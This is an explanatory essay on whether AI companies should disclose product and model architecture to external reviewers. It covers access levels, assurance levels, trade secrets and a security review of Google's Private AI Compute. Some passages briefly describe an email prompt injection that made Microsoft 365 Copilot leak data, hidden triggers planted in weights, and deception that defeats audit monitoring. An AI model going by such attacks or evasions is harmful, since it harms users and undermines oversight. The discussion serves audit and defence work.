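# Should a company show its AI product's architecture to external reviewers? What such disclosure can and cannot achieve

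## What a company can show outside reviewers of an AI product

A company that builds an AI product can keep the product's design and safety tests private, show them to chosen outsiders who promise confidentiality, or publish them. An external reviewer is any person or body outside the company that examines the product or the company's claims about it, whoever pays, such as a security firm, a research institute, a government agency or an academic with an ordinary account. Demand for such review has grown. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, lists industry calls, recent state laws, federal bills and executive action in the United States, all meant to make outside assessment of AI more formal. What a reviewer can learn depends first on which parts of a product the company is able to show.

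### One refund request, step by step

Larkfield, a company invented for this example, sells household appliances online and runs a customer-service assistant on its website. It rents access to the assistant's language model from another company, the model provider, rather than training its own. Larkfield sends text to the model over the internet.

A customer writes that a washing machine bought five weeks ago is leaking and asks for a refund. Larkfield's software combines this message with standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the customer never sees. These set a polite tone, restrict the conversation to Larkfield's products and rule out refunds after sixty days. The software then searches a document store for the returns policy and the customer's order and adds the relevant passages, a step called retrieval. All of this text goes to the provider's servers, where the model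 outputs a request to use a tool, a small program that issues refunds. Larkfield's code checks that the amount is within the £300 limit and pays the refund. The model then drafts a reply, and a safety filter, which is a separate, smaller program, screens it for abusive or private content before the customer reads it. A log records the message, the retrieved passages, the tool request, the filter's score and the reply.

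Reviewers could ask Larkfield about three things that people often confuse: model architecture, product architecture and evaluation practices. Model architecture is the design of the trained model, including its type, layers, size and the way its parts connect. It reveals less about behaviour than reviewers might expect, because behaviour also depends on the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and two models of identical design can have quite different weights. Product architecture is the whole system around the model, which at Larkfield means the instructions, the document store, the refund tool, the filter, the log and the servers they run on. Evaluation practices are how a company tests its product, including the tests, conditions and thresholds it uses and what it does with the results. Larkfield might, for example, run 500 old complaints through the assistant before every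 change and hold the change back if more than 2% end in a wrong decision.

Larkfield can open its product architecture and its evaluation practices to anyone it likes. It cannot show the model's architecture or weights, because it has never held them. (A company that builds on a model with published weights is better placed; *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as partly open examples, while noting that competition has made many developers more secretive about their architectures.)

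Most companies seem to be in Larkfield's position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence, and reports that nearly all of them run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A few of the 30, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, come from the firms that make those models, so the count slightly overstates how many products depend on another company's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) explains that a business that deploys someone else's model usually has the logs, the instructions, the document store and the record of tool use, but not the weights or the training data.

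A company can still show reviewers a good deal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imaginary financial adviser's assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be a corrupted entry in the document store, hostile text inserted into a prompt, a weak check on the transaction tool, poisoned training data or an update to the model. The adviser's own records are relevant to the first three, but only the model provider can examine the training data. For the same reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit of a company like Larkfield is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

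### Who gets to look

Larkfield could publish its instructions, a diagram of the system and its test results. Customers and journalists could then read them, but so could anyone looking for a way around the filter. Few companies publish much. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 safety-related entries for 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the entries. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication could ever be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

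Reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see more, such as source code or logs containing customers' names. The agreement sets what they may examine, for how long, and what they may say afterwards. It may also give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the reviewer's report before publication. Outsiders seldom learn these terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers negotiate them case by case and can substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication.

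A regulator may be able to demand documents that a company would not hand over under any contract, and to punish the company for what they contain, but it can still lack evidence. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the regulator is the worst informed of the investigators. It arrives after the harm with only the assistant's outputs and must ask the provider for the rest, and there is no standard procedure for doing so.

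### Three kinds of access

Most of the terms for describing reviewers' access come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They took "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for documents and other background material. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still sorts an auditor's evidence by these terms.

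With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. A reviewer of the Larkfield assistant would pose as a customer hundreds of times, sending honest complaints, false ones, threats and trick questions. This can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none, because there are far too many possible messages to try. It also makes causes hard to identify. If the assistant turns down a valid claim, the reviewer sees the same refusal whether the cause is the instructions, a badly chosen passage from the returns policy, the model or the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

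White-box access also lets the reviewer inspect or run the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of pandering to its users' politics. Querying the model only gives a reviewer examples of its behavior. With access to the activations, the reviewer can check whether they differ between users who have said they are conservative and those who have said they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart, that is much stronger evidence than query results that the model does not pander in this way. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether the activations of the model behind Larkfield's assistant differ when a customer writes poor English. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short round of further training, which can bring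 back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to train away. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and still under study.

Only the model provider could grant any of this, and it can do so without handing over the weights. Reviewers can run their procedures on the provider's servers through an interface that prevents copying, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's operator. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of enclaves involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

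A reviewer with complete access to the model would still learn nothing about Larkfield's £300 limit. For that, the reviewer needs documentation access, which means seeing design documents, code, training information or internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. The reviewer learns from the code that a program enforces the limit. If Larkfield had only written the limit into the model's instructions, a persistent customer might have persuaded the model to exceed it. The reviewer also notices in the test records that all 500 complaints are in English, and so writes some in Polish. Casper and colleagues argue that internal test results are especially useful because they help a reviewer find what the company has not tried, and they also show how the company responded when a test went badly.

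Documents may describe a different product from the one customers use. Larkfield could show a reviewer one version of its filter and run another, deliberately or through neglect. Part of this problem can be solved by build equivalence, which is proof that the software running in the product was built from the code the reviewer read. Remote attestation serves a similar purpose by having a chip issue a signed statement, which outsiders can check, of what software it is running. Neither method helps much if the provider quietly updates the rented model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of a model's version among the field's unsolved problems.

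Writers disagree about what "grey-box" access means. Casper and colleagues use the term for a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to everything Larkfield holds, including logs and instructions, with no view of the internals. Readers therefore learn little from a review that reports "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the reviewer saw.

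### Information, time and degrees of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes describing a review along three separate dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper deals with tests of dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, but much of its scheme fits an ordinary product. For example, it distinguishes three levels of information about how a company has set up its system. At the minimal level, the reviewer receives the system prompt and a list of the tools and permissions. A substantial disclosure adds the non-public configuration of those tools and of data access, and a comprehensive one adds the architecture of the software that builds the prompts and manages the model's successive steps. For internal tests, disclosure ranges from bare assertions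 about the results, to a description of the method, to full reports and transcripts.

Of the things a company can give reviewers, time is the easiest for outsiders to overlook. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Giving reviewers more of one thing does not make up for a lack of another. A reviewer with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation, and no amount of documentation will reliably expose a hidden trigger planted in the weights.

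The same authors group the dimensions into three Access Levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They consider AL2 feasible for developers today. The labels are rough, since AL1 includes the architecture of the safety filters, which the authors elsewhere class as substantial information.

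Access Levels describe what a reviewer receives. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far anyone should trust the reviewer's conclusion. These run from a short check that takes the company largely at its word to continuous verification that assumes the company may be lying.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
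| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions of a system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked out from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
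| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs kept secret | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections without notice, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Wholly new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |

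Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the baseline for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates, and several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for them.

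The scheme covers developers of frontier models and expressly excludes firms that only deploy them, so it would apply to Larkfield's provider but not to Larkfield. One of its warnings is still relevant to Larkfield. A system's real behaviour depends on prompts, filters, retrieval sources and tool permissions, and a company can change any of these in an afternoon without touching the model. Brundage and colleagues call the result configuration drift. They want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. If a reviewer approved the Larkfield assistant in March and someone raised the refund limit to £3,000 in April, the approval would not cover the assistant in May.

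### Transparency, audit and accountability

Suppose Larkfield publishes its test results and announces that the assistant decides fewer than 2% of complaints wrongly. This is transparency, because the information is available, even though nobody has checked it yet. An audit checks stated claims, or conformity to a stated standard, and reports a conclusion. An auditor might replay the 500 complaints, add 500 more, and report an error rate of 6%.

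In the standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply this definition to software consider transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) similarly concludes that openness inside a government body produces public accountability only when outsiders are entitled to the information and someone can impose sanctions, and that auditors can supply part of that structure if they have a right to see what they need.

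An audit can also change very little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that the law's scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect.

The effect of Larkfield's review depends on who sees the 6% figure and what they can do about it. If the contract gives the company a broad right to redact, it can remove the figure from the published report, and the customers whose valid claims the assistant refused will never learn of it. If a consumer-protection agency receives the full report and has the power to fine, Larkfield must account for the figure. A supply contract could also grant access without a statute. A manufacturer that sells through Larkfield could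 require the right to see the unredacted report and to end the contract if the error rate stays above 2%.

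## The arguments for and against showing the design

Larkfield could let an auditor replay 500 complaints without explaining how its assistant works. People who agree that outsiders should test AI products disagree about whether Larkfield should also show the auditor the assistant's design.

### What reviewers gain

A company's own testers share its assumptions and deadlines. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that developers under commercial pressure can have blind spots even when they mean well. One of its examples concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and files. In early 2025, independent researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft had released Copilot with a flaw that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make it leak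 private data to an attacker.

The example supports outside testing but does not show that testers need to see the design, since anyone who can send an email can look for this kind of flaw. Developers also know their own systems far better than outside testers do. Hurel and colleagues accept this and recommend outside tests in addition to internal ones.

The argument for showing the design is that it helps reviewers decide where to look. In one example from Casper and colleagues, a reviewer who learns that a narrow group of people rated the model's answers during training can test for the biases that group is likely to share. A reviewer who receives the model versions from before and after a safety fix can check whether the fix worked. Knowing how a developer built a system also helps reviewers interpret what they find. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*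 (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing looks less impressive to someone who knows that collections of TikZ animals exist online and may have been in the training data.

However, reviewers must rewrite a test fitted to one design whenever the developer changes the architecture or they move to a rival's product. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a test which uses only inputs and outputs still works in both cases. A reviewer who begins with the company's documents may also absorb the company's ideas about what could go wrong, so it seems sensible to run some general tests before reading them.

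Showing the design also makes a company's claims easier to check, and outsiders can currently check few of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they make public. Twelve published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Three published evidence that their safety measures work, but none did so in a repeatable form.

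A company could still give reviewers one version of a model and customers another. Bucknall and colleagues think it has a motive to do this because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would let reviewers and customers check whether they have the same version without learning anything about the design. This only helps if the company labels each version truthfully, which is why build equivalence and remote attestation matter.

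Finally, a company that has to explain its design may notice something wrong with it. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began counting an emoji reaction as five "likes" when ranking posts in users' feeds. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the "angry" emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit might have made the company justify the number five or drop it. Casper and colleagues similarly expect developers to take fewer risks if they know an auditor will read about their methods.

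Both are predictions rather than findings. The Facebook case also suggests a limit, since people inside the company knew about the problem for about two years before anyone outside did. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might also have known and been unable to say so. A company that expects outsiders to read its internal test reports could write fewer of them, unless someone requires it to keep records.

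### Trade secrets

Leading developers used to describe their models in some detail. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of layers and weights, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. OpenAI cited safety and "the competitive landscape" (quoted by Bucknall and colleagues). A rival that could read about an improvement would save the cost of discovering it. By one estimate, improvements in algorithms, including new architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

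Google adds that a competitor could work out its proprietary approach by combining facts that are harmless on their own: the computing power used in training, the number of weights, the architecture and the outline of the training data. In its answers to the Index's questions about Gemini 2.5, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a common design that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. It withholds the model's size and components.

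Many developers evidently agree. Wan and colleagues report an average transparency score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall is partly due to a harder test, which kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, and to fewer companies submitting their own reports (seven, down from 14). But some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

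Four of the questions are about the model itself. The table gives the results for each developer's main model as of May 2025, calculated from the scores and totals that Wan and colleagues report.

| Developer | Publishes weights | Basic properties, including type and size | Detailed description of architecture | Earlier models it derives from | Time and computing power needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
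| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writer | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the five developers that publish their weights describe their architecture in detail. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can work out most of its architecture, so these companies had little left to keep secret.

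All this shows that developers value secrecy, which is a reason not to publish the design but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few reviewers in confidence. Casper and colleagues observe that financial auditors routinely see sensitive information, under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, and that more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Showing reviewers the design is a real risk because a leak cannot be undone, but companies already accept a similar risk whenever a researcher resigns.

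IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model. A company that has spent far more on a model has more to lose from openness, so IBM's example does not prove that openness would do other companies little harm.

Companies also keep secrets for reasons other than protecting trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may hide their training data to protect themselves from copyright claims. This motive has little to do with architecture, but it is a reason to ask a company which secret it is protecting and from whom. Larkfield would struggle to answer, because its product architecture is much like that of other retailers and a competitor would learn little from a diagram.

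### Help to attackers

Google also gives security as a reason not to disclose. It told Stanford CRFM that detailed reporting on training data would show attackers how to manipulate it. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about safety measures, since someone who knows how a filter works can get round it more easily.

The traditional reply is Kerckhoffs's principle. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine and its instructions, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak eventually, and a key is far easier to replace than a design. Security engineers have since applied the idea to software. On this view, if Larkfield's assistant is safe only while nobody knows how it works, it is not safe now. A limit enforced by code satisfies the principle, because a customer who knows about the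 £300 limit still cannot get the tool to pay £301.

The principle fits the language model less well because it has no key. Its resistance to manipulation comes from training, which is never complete and which a developer cannot redo overnight after a leak. Hurel and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the system prompt can write better-targeted instructions to override it, and that internal test results reveal known weaknesses.

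Even for ordinary code, the principle depends on defenders repairing the flaws that openness reveals. In 2026, however, AI models have been finding software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and attackers can use the same models. A company that publishes its code today can expect a much faster search for flaws than it would have faced a few years ago, and it needs enough engineers to handle the results.

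However, secrecy offers less protection than it might seem to. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had no access to either model's internals. They developed the attacks on models with published weights and found that the same text also worked on the private ones. A company can also disclose useful information about its security without weakening it. Eight of the 13 developers in the Index, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues judge that this reduces their security little or not at all.

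### Secure access as a middle course

A company can avoid most of the danger of publishing its design by showing it to reviewers under controlled conditions. Hurel and colleagues developed a framework for this by consulting 39 experts, including in three workshops between October and December 2025. It covers private evaluators of closed models, but not regulators. The researchers match each type of access, such as sending queries or reading weights, with the harms it could lead to, such as model theft or tampering. They rate a risk as high when the attack would be much harder without that access.

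The paper ranks permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, because a malicious reviewer could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Sending queries and seeing evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, but someone who sends enough queries can train an imitation of the model on the answers. The paper also warns that two ordinary failures, stolen passwords and accounts left open after the review, make every other risk worse.

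Their remedies are mostly standard practice in computer security. The developer vets reviewers, logs their sessions, and gives them only the access their task needs. Reviewers work in an environment from which they cannot export anything, using credentials that expire automatically. The contract requires them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, but it could not control what happened to the files afterward. The complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. If the researchers had worked on Meta's servers instead, they could have run most of the same experiments without holding a copy.

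Google supported the RUSI project, and developers have an interest in a framework that treats reviewers as a source of risk. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and most of their examples of harm come from outside third-party evaluation. Some of the controls also disadvantage reviewers. A developer that logs every query can see the test questions and train its next model to answer them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a review is only trustworthy if the reviewer has secrets too. Technical methods can protect both sides' secrets, and one has been tried on Gemini.

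### Cost and delay

Review takes staff away from other work and may hold up a release. When Wan and colleagues asked companies to take part in the Index, one declined because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Those that agreed had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer the 100 questions. They then corrected or added to about 19 of their answers on average.

Company size does not seem to explain which companies accept this burden willingly. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google or Amazon, yet they came second and third. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Showing reviewers the design can also save them work. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work for training a model further, and an auditor who receives those settings does not have to repeat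 the search.

The objection that review causes delay is harder to answer. Waiting for a review holds up the release, but releasing first exposes customers to any problems the review later finds. Larkfield could reasonably release a new reply template first and have it reviewed later, but not a tenfold increase in the refund limit.

### False reassurance

A favourable review can leave the public worse informed than no review if people take it to mean more than it does. Cen and Alur show how easily this happens by treating an audit as a statistical test. Let g(f) be the amount by which a system f exceeds a permitted limit, so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. In Larkfield's case, g(f) is the assistant's true error rate minus 2%. An auditor who presumes compliance will announce a breach only if a compliant system would be very unlikely to produce the errors observed.

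Suppose that "very unlikely" means less than 5% of the time. Larkfield hands over 100 complaints, and the auditor finds that the assistant decided four of them wrongly. A system with a true error rate of 2% would make four or more mistakes in about 14% of such samples, so Larkfield passes. If Larkfield had handed over 500 complaints and the auditor had found 20 mistakes, the observed error rate would still be 4%, but a compliant system would make that many mistakes only about 0.3% of the time. Larkfield would fail, so it does better by handing over fewer complaints.

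Cen and Alur point out that the auditor can reverse the presumption. Larkfield then has to prove that its error rate is below 2%, which would take 149 complaints without a mistake, so 100 would not be enough. This gives the company a reason to supply more evidence. New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which is Cen and Alur's main example, calls for "statistically significant" audits but does not specify which presumption applies. An employer could therefore pass either because its tool is fair or because it released too little data to show whether it is.

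Documents about a design can also mislead by impressing people who cannot use them. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should first ask who will read a disclosure and what that reader has to decide. They write that benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope.) Larkfield's architecture diagram would be useful to a security reviewer, but its customers would learn more from the error rate.

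The risk that a review will falsely reassure people is a good reason to make reviewers state what they saw, how much of it, and what they assumed. It doesn't justify showing them less, because a review based on less evidence misleads people more easily.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a more basic objection, that people who call for transparency tend to assume anyone who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to hold someone responsible. But a company can bury the important facts under a mass of documents, and readers who do understand them may have no power to act.

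*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, argues that reading a program's source code often does not tell an expert how the program will behave, and that publishing the code does not prove that it was used to make any particular decision. The paper proposes that an organisation use cryptography to commit to a set of rules in advance. The organisation could later prove that it followed the rules without revealing them.

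Both works are about automated systems in general, but their objection is stronger for some parts of an AI product than for others. A programmer wrote Larkfield's refund tool, so a reviewer can read the lines that compare each refund with £300, check that no other route leads to a payment, and be fairly confident about what the tool will do with a request nobody has tried. The language model contains billions of weights, set by training rather than by a programmer, and they include no line that sets out when to refuse a claim. Cen and Alur write that an auditor who sees only the architecture can spot an obvious mistake but cannot establish whether the model complies with a rule.

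So a reviewer cannot approve a model just by reading about it. The objection is much weaker against showing product architecture, because people wrote most of it and others can read what they wrote. Product architecture is also the part that a company like Larkfield is free to show.

### How much access a reviewer needs

Some companies have argued that reviewers have little need to see an AI system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who consider black-box access insufficient, call the claim unsubstantiated.

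Cen and Alur seem at first to side with Google. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model, and conclude that black-box access to the trained model is the only kind an auditor must have. The model's answers are direct evidence about what customers use, while the data, training procedure and architecture are only indirect evidence, because each can lead to many different models. Black-box access also exposes few secrets and costs relatively little.

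These positions are compatible, because Cen and Alur say what every audit needs and Casper and colleagues say that a rigorous audit needs more. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, both of which can matter in court. Casper and colleagues include queries among the methods a white-box reviewer can use. An auditor who read all of Larkfield's documents but never sent the assistant a message would not meet either paper's standard.

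Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and they worry about audits too specialised to repeat on other systems, whereas Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Much of this disagreement disappears once someone specifies what the audit is meant to find out. New York's law, for example, concerns whether a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races at different rates. An auditor can estimate those rates by running a suitable set of applications through the tool, and Cen and Alur doubt that this would require more than black-box access. To find out whether the employer had known about a disparity and ignored it, the auditor would have to read the employer's records, because test applications could not show this.

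Cen and Alur are too confident when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. This is true only if the auditor tests the system that customers use, and Cen and Alur leave the problem of ensuring that for future work.

### X publishes its recommendation code

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) publicly released much of the code that chooses posts for a user's main feed. Readers could see how the system gathered candidate posts, ranked them and filtered the results. They learned, for example, that about half of the posts came from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere. Cen and Alur take the release as evidence that a system's design can be the easiest part of it for outsiders to interpret.

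The company left out the trained weights, the training data, the advertising code and parts of the safety and abuse code. Without the weights and users' data, outsiders could not rerun the ranking to find out why a given post had reached a given person. They also could not confirm that the published code was the code running on the company's servers.

X published code again in January 2026, for a new system. A model adapted from Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI, now predicted how likely a user was to like, answer or share each post, and X had removed most of the hand-written rules. The code still showed how posts moved through the system, but it revealed less than the 2023 code about which posts would do well, because more of that now depended on what the model had learned. Reviewers could not tell from the code whether X favoured one political party. To find out, they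 would have to set up accounts that behaved like different kinds of users and compare the posts each one received, which they could have done without the code.

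## Google's Private AI Compute: a security firm reviews the design

Private AI Compute is a Google service that runs AI features for phones on Google's servers. Before launching it in November 2025, Google hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to examine the design, and the firm published a summary of its findings. Google showed the firm the service's product architecture, but the review did not cover Gemini's model architecture.

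### What Google promised

A phone can run a small AI model, but the larger Gemini models need a data centre. To use them, the phone must send data its owner may consider private, such as messages, photos or the contents of the screen. A company that runs a server can normally read whatever the server processes. Google promised in its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025), that this data would be accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google".

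The first features to use the service were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app, which could now summarise recordings in more languages. According to Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), administrators cannot read users' data even in an emergency, and the servers discard the data when the session ends.

### How a request travels

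*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, NCC's public report (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), describes the system in enough detail to follow a single request, such as a Pixel owner asking Recorder to summarise a meeting.

The phone first has to prove that it is a genuine device without revealing whose it is. A Google server checks the phone's built-in certificate and confirms that the phone has not sent too many requests. The server then signs a token that serves as an admission ticket. The phone disguises the token with a random number before sending it and removes the disguise from the signed version. The server therefore signs the token without seeing its contents, and Google cannot tell which phone requested it when it is used later.

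The phone presents the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay forwards the encrypted transcript of the meeting to Google's servers for processing, but hides the phone's internet address from them. Cloudflare or Fastly can see which phone sent the data but cannot read it.

The transcript next reaches a frontend server, which forwards it to an orchestration server. The orchestration server picks a machine with TPUs, chips that Google designs for AI, and Gemini writes the summary there. Before the summary goes back to the phone, safety modules check that it complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted text.

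The frontend, orchestration and safety servers run in secure enclaves on AMD chips, which hide the data from Google's own technicians. The TPU machines rely on protections that Google designed itself. Nobody can log in to them and run commands.

### What the consultants examined

Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review. In April and May 2025 they spent 21 of these on the overall architecture. Between June and September they spent 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on particular components: the relay, the frontend's source code, the ledger in which Google records its software, and the limits on what the servers can send out. They spent the remaining 15 writing the public report.

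Google gave the reviewers documentation, pointed them to the relevant code and answered their questions in a dedicated chat. The review did not cover the AMD enclave platform, the phone apps or the code of the encryption protocol that Google's servers use to communicate with each other. These are large omissions, because the privacy of the whole system depends on the enclaves working and the apps determine what leaves the phone.

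The consultants sometimes had to take Google's word, even on matters within the review's scope. When a program crashes, a computer may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, and here that copy could contain somebody's messages. Google had switched this feature off. The consultants did not have permission to check this on Google's systems, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs on purpose and showed that no copy appeared. Google's documentation describes those three as the only programs that handle users' raw data, but the consultants could not confirm this. They also looked only briefly at more than 370 connections to other Google services, and some of the links that should have explained a service did not work.

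Anderson and colleagues recommended that Google also test the running system, to check that the controls work as designed.

### What they found

The consultants reported 11 problems. They rated three medium, four low and four informational, and none high or critical. The table lists the problems that matter most to users.

| Problem | Rating | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could exhaust a program's memory by flooding it with messages | Medium | Working on a fix |
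| An attacker could do the same with bogus attestation data, sent before the encrypted connection is set up | Medium | Working on a fix |
| An insider could identify a user by matching the time of a phone's token request with the time of a query | Medium | Called the risk theoretical, because many people use the service at once; a mitigation is in development |
| The two ends of a connection do not check a complete record of the messages that set it up, which may allow attacks | Low | Designing a fix |
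| A malicious app could use up a phone's quota and lock its owner out of the service | Low | Investigating |
| Engineers studying a crash can see a program's error messages, which might contain user data | Informational | Says that its software already strips user data from these messages, though a bug in that software is possible |

All 11 still had the status "Reported" when NCC published, so readers could not tell which ones Google had fixed. The ratings are also slightly inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues call the overall risk from denial of service low in their summary, but they rate both memory problems medium in their full list.

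Both memory problems and the incomplete record are in Oak Session, a library whose source code is public, so anyone could have found them without Google's help. Showing reviewers the design clearly helped with the timing problem, which depends on how several of Google's servers exchange messages during a four-step process. Someone testing the service from a phone would see very little of that. Google's engineers acknowledged in an interview with the consultants that some weakness of this kind was inherent in the design. Anderson and colleagues consider it the most prominent risk to users' privacy because a lone insider could in principle exploit it and would probably go unnoticed, though they think this would be hard to do.

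The review covered privacy and security, so it offers no evidence on whether Gemini's answers are accurate or safe. The consultants considered where the safety modules sit in the system and how data reaches them, but did not test how well the modules catch harmful text. If Recorder summarized a meeting as approving a budget it had rejected, Google would still have kept its privacy promise.

### Remote attestation

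The consultants read the frontend's source code in the summer of 2025. Remote attestation is meant to give a Pixel owner who uses Recorder months later some reason to believe that the servers are running that same code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation works and describes using enclaves to test a Gemini model while the tester and developer kept their secrets from each other.

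As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next by computing its hash before handing over control. A hash, or digest, is a short string of characters that identifies a program. Changing a single character of the program produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second program with the same hash.

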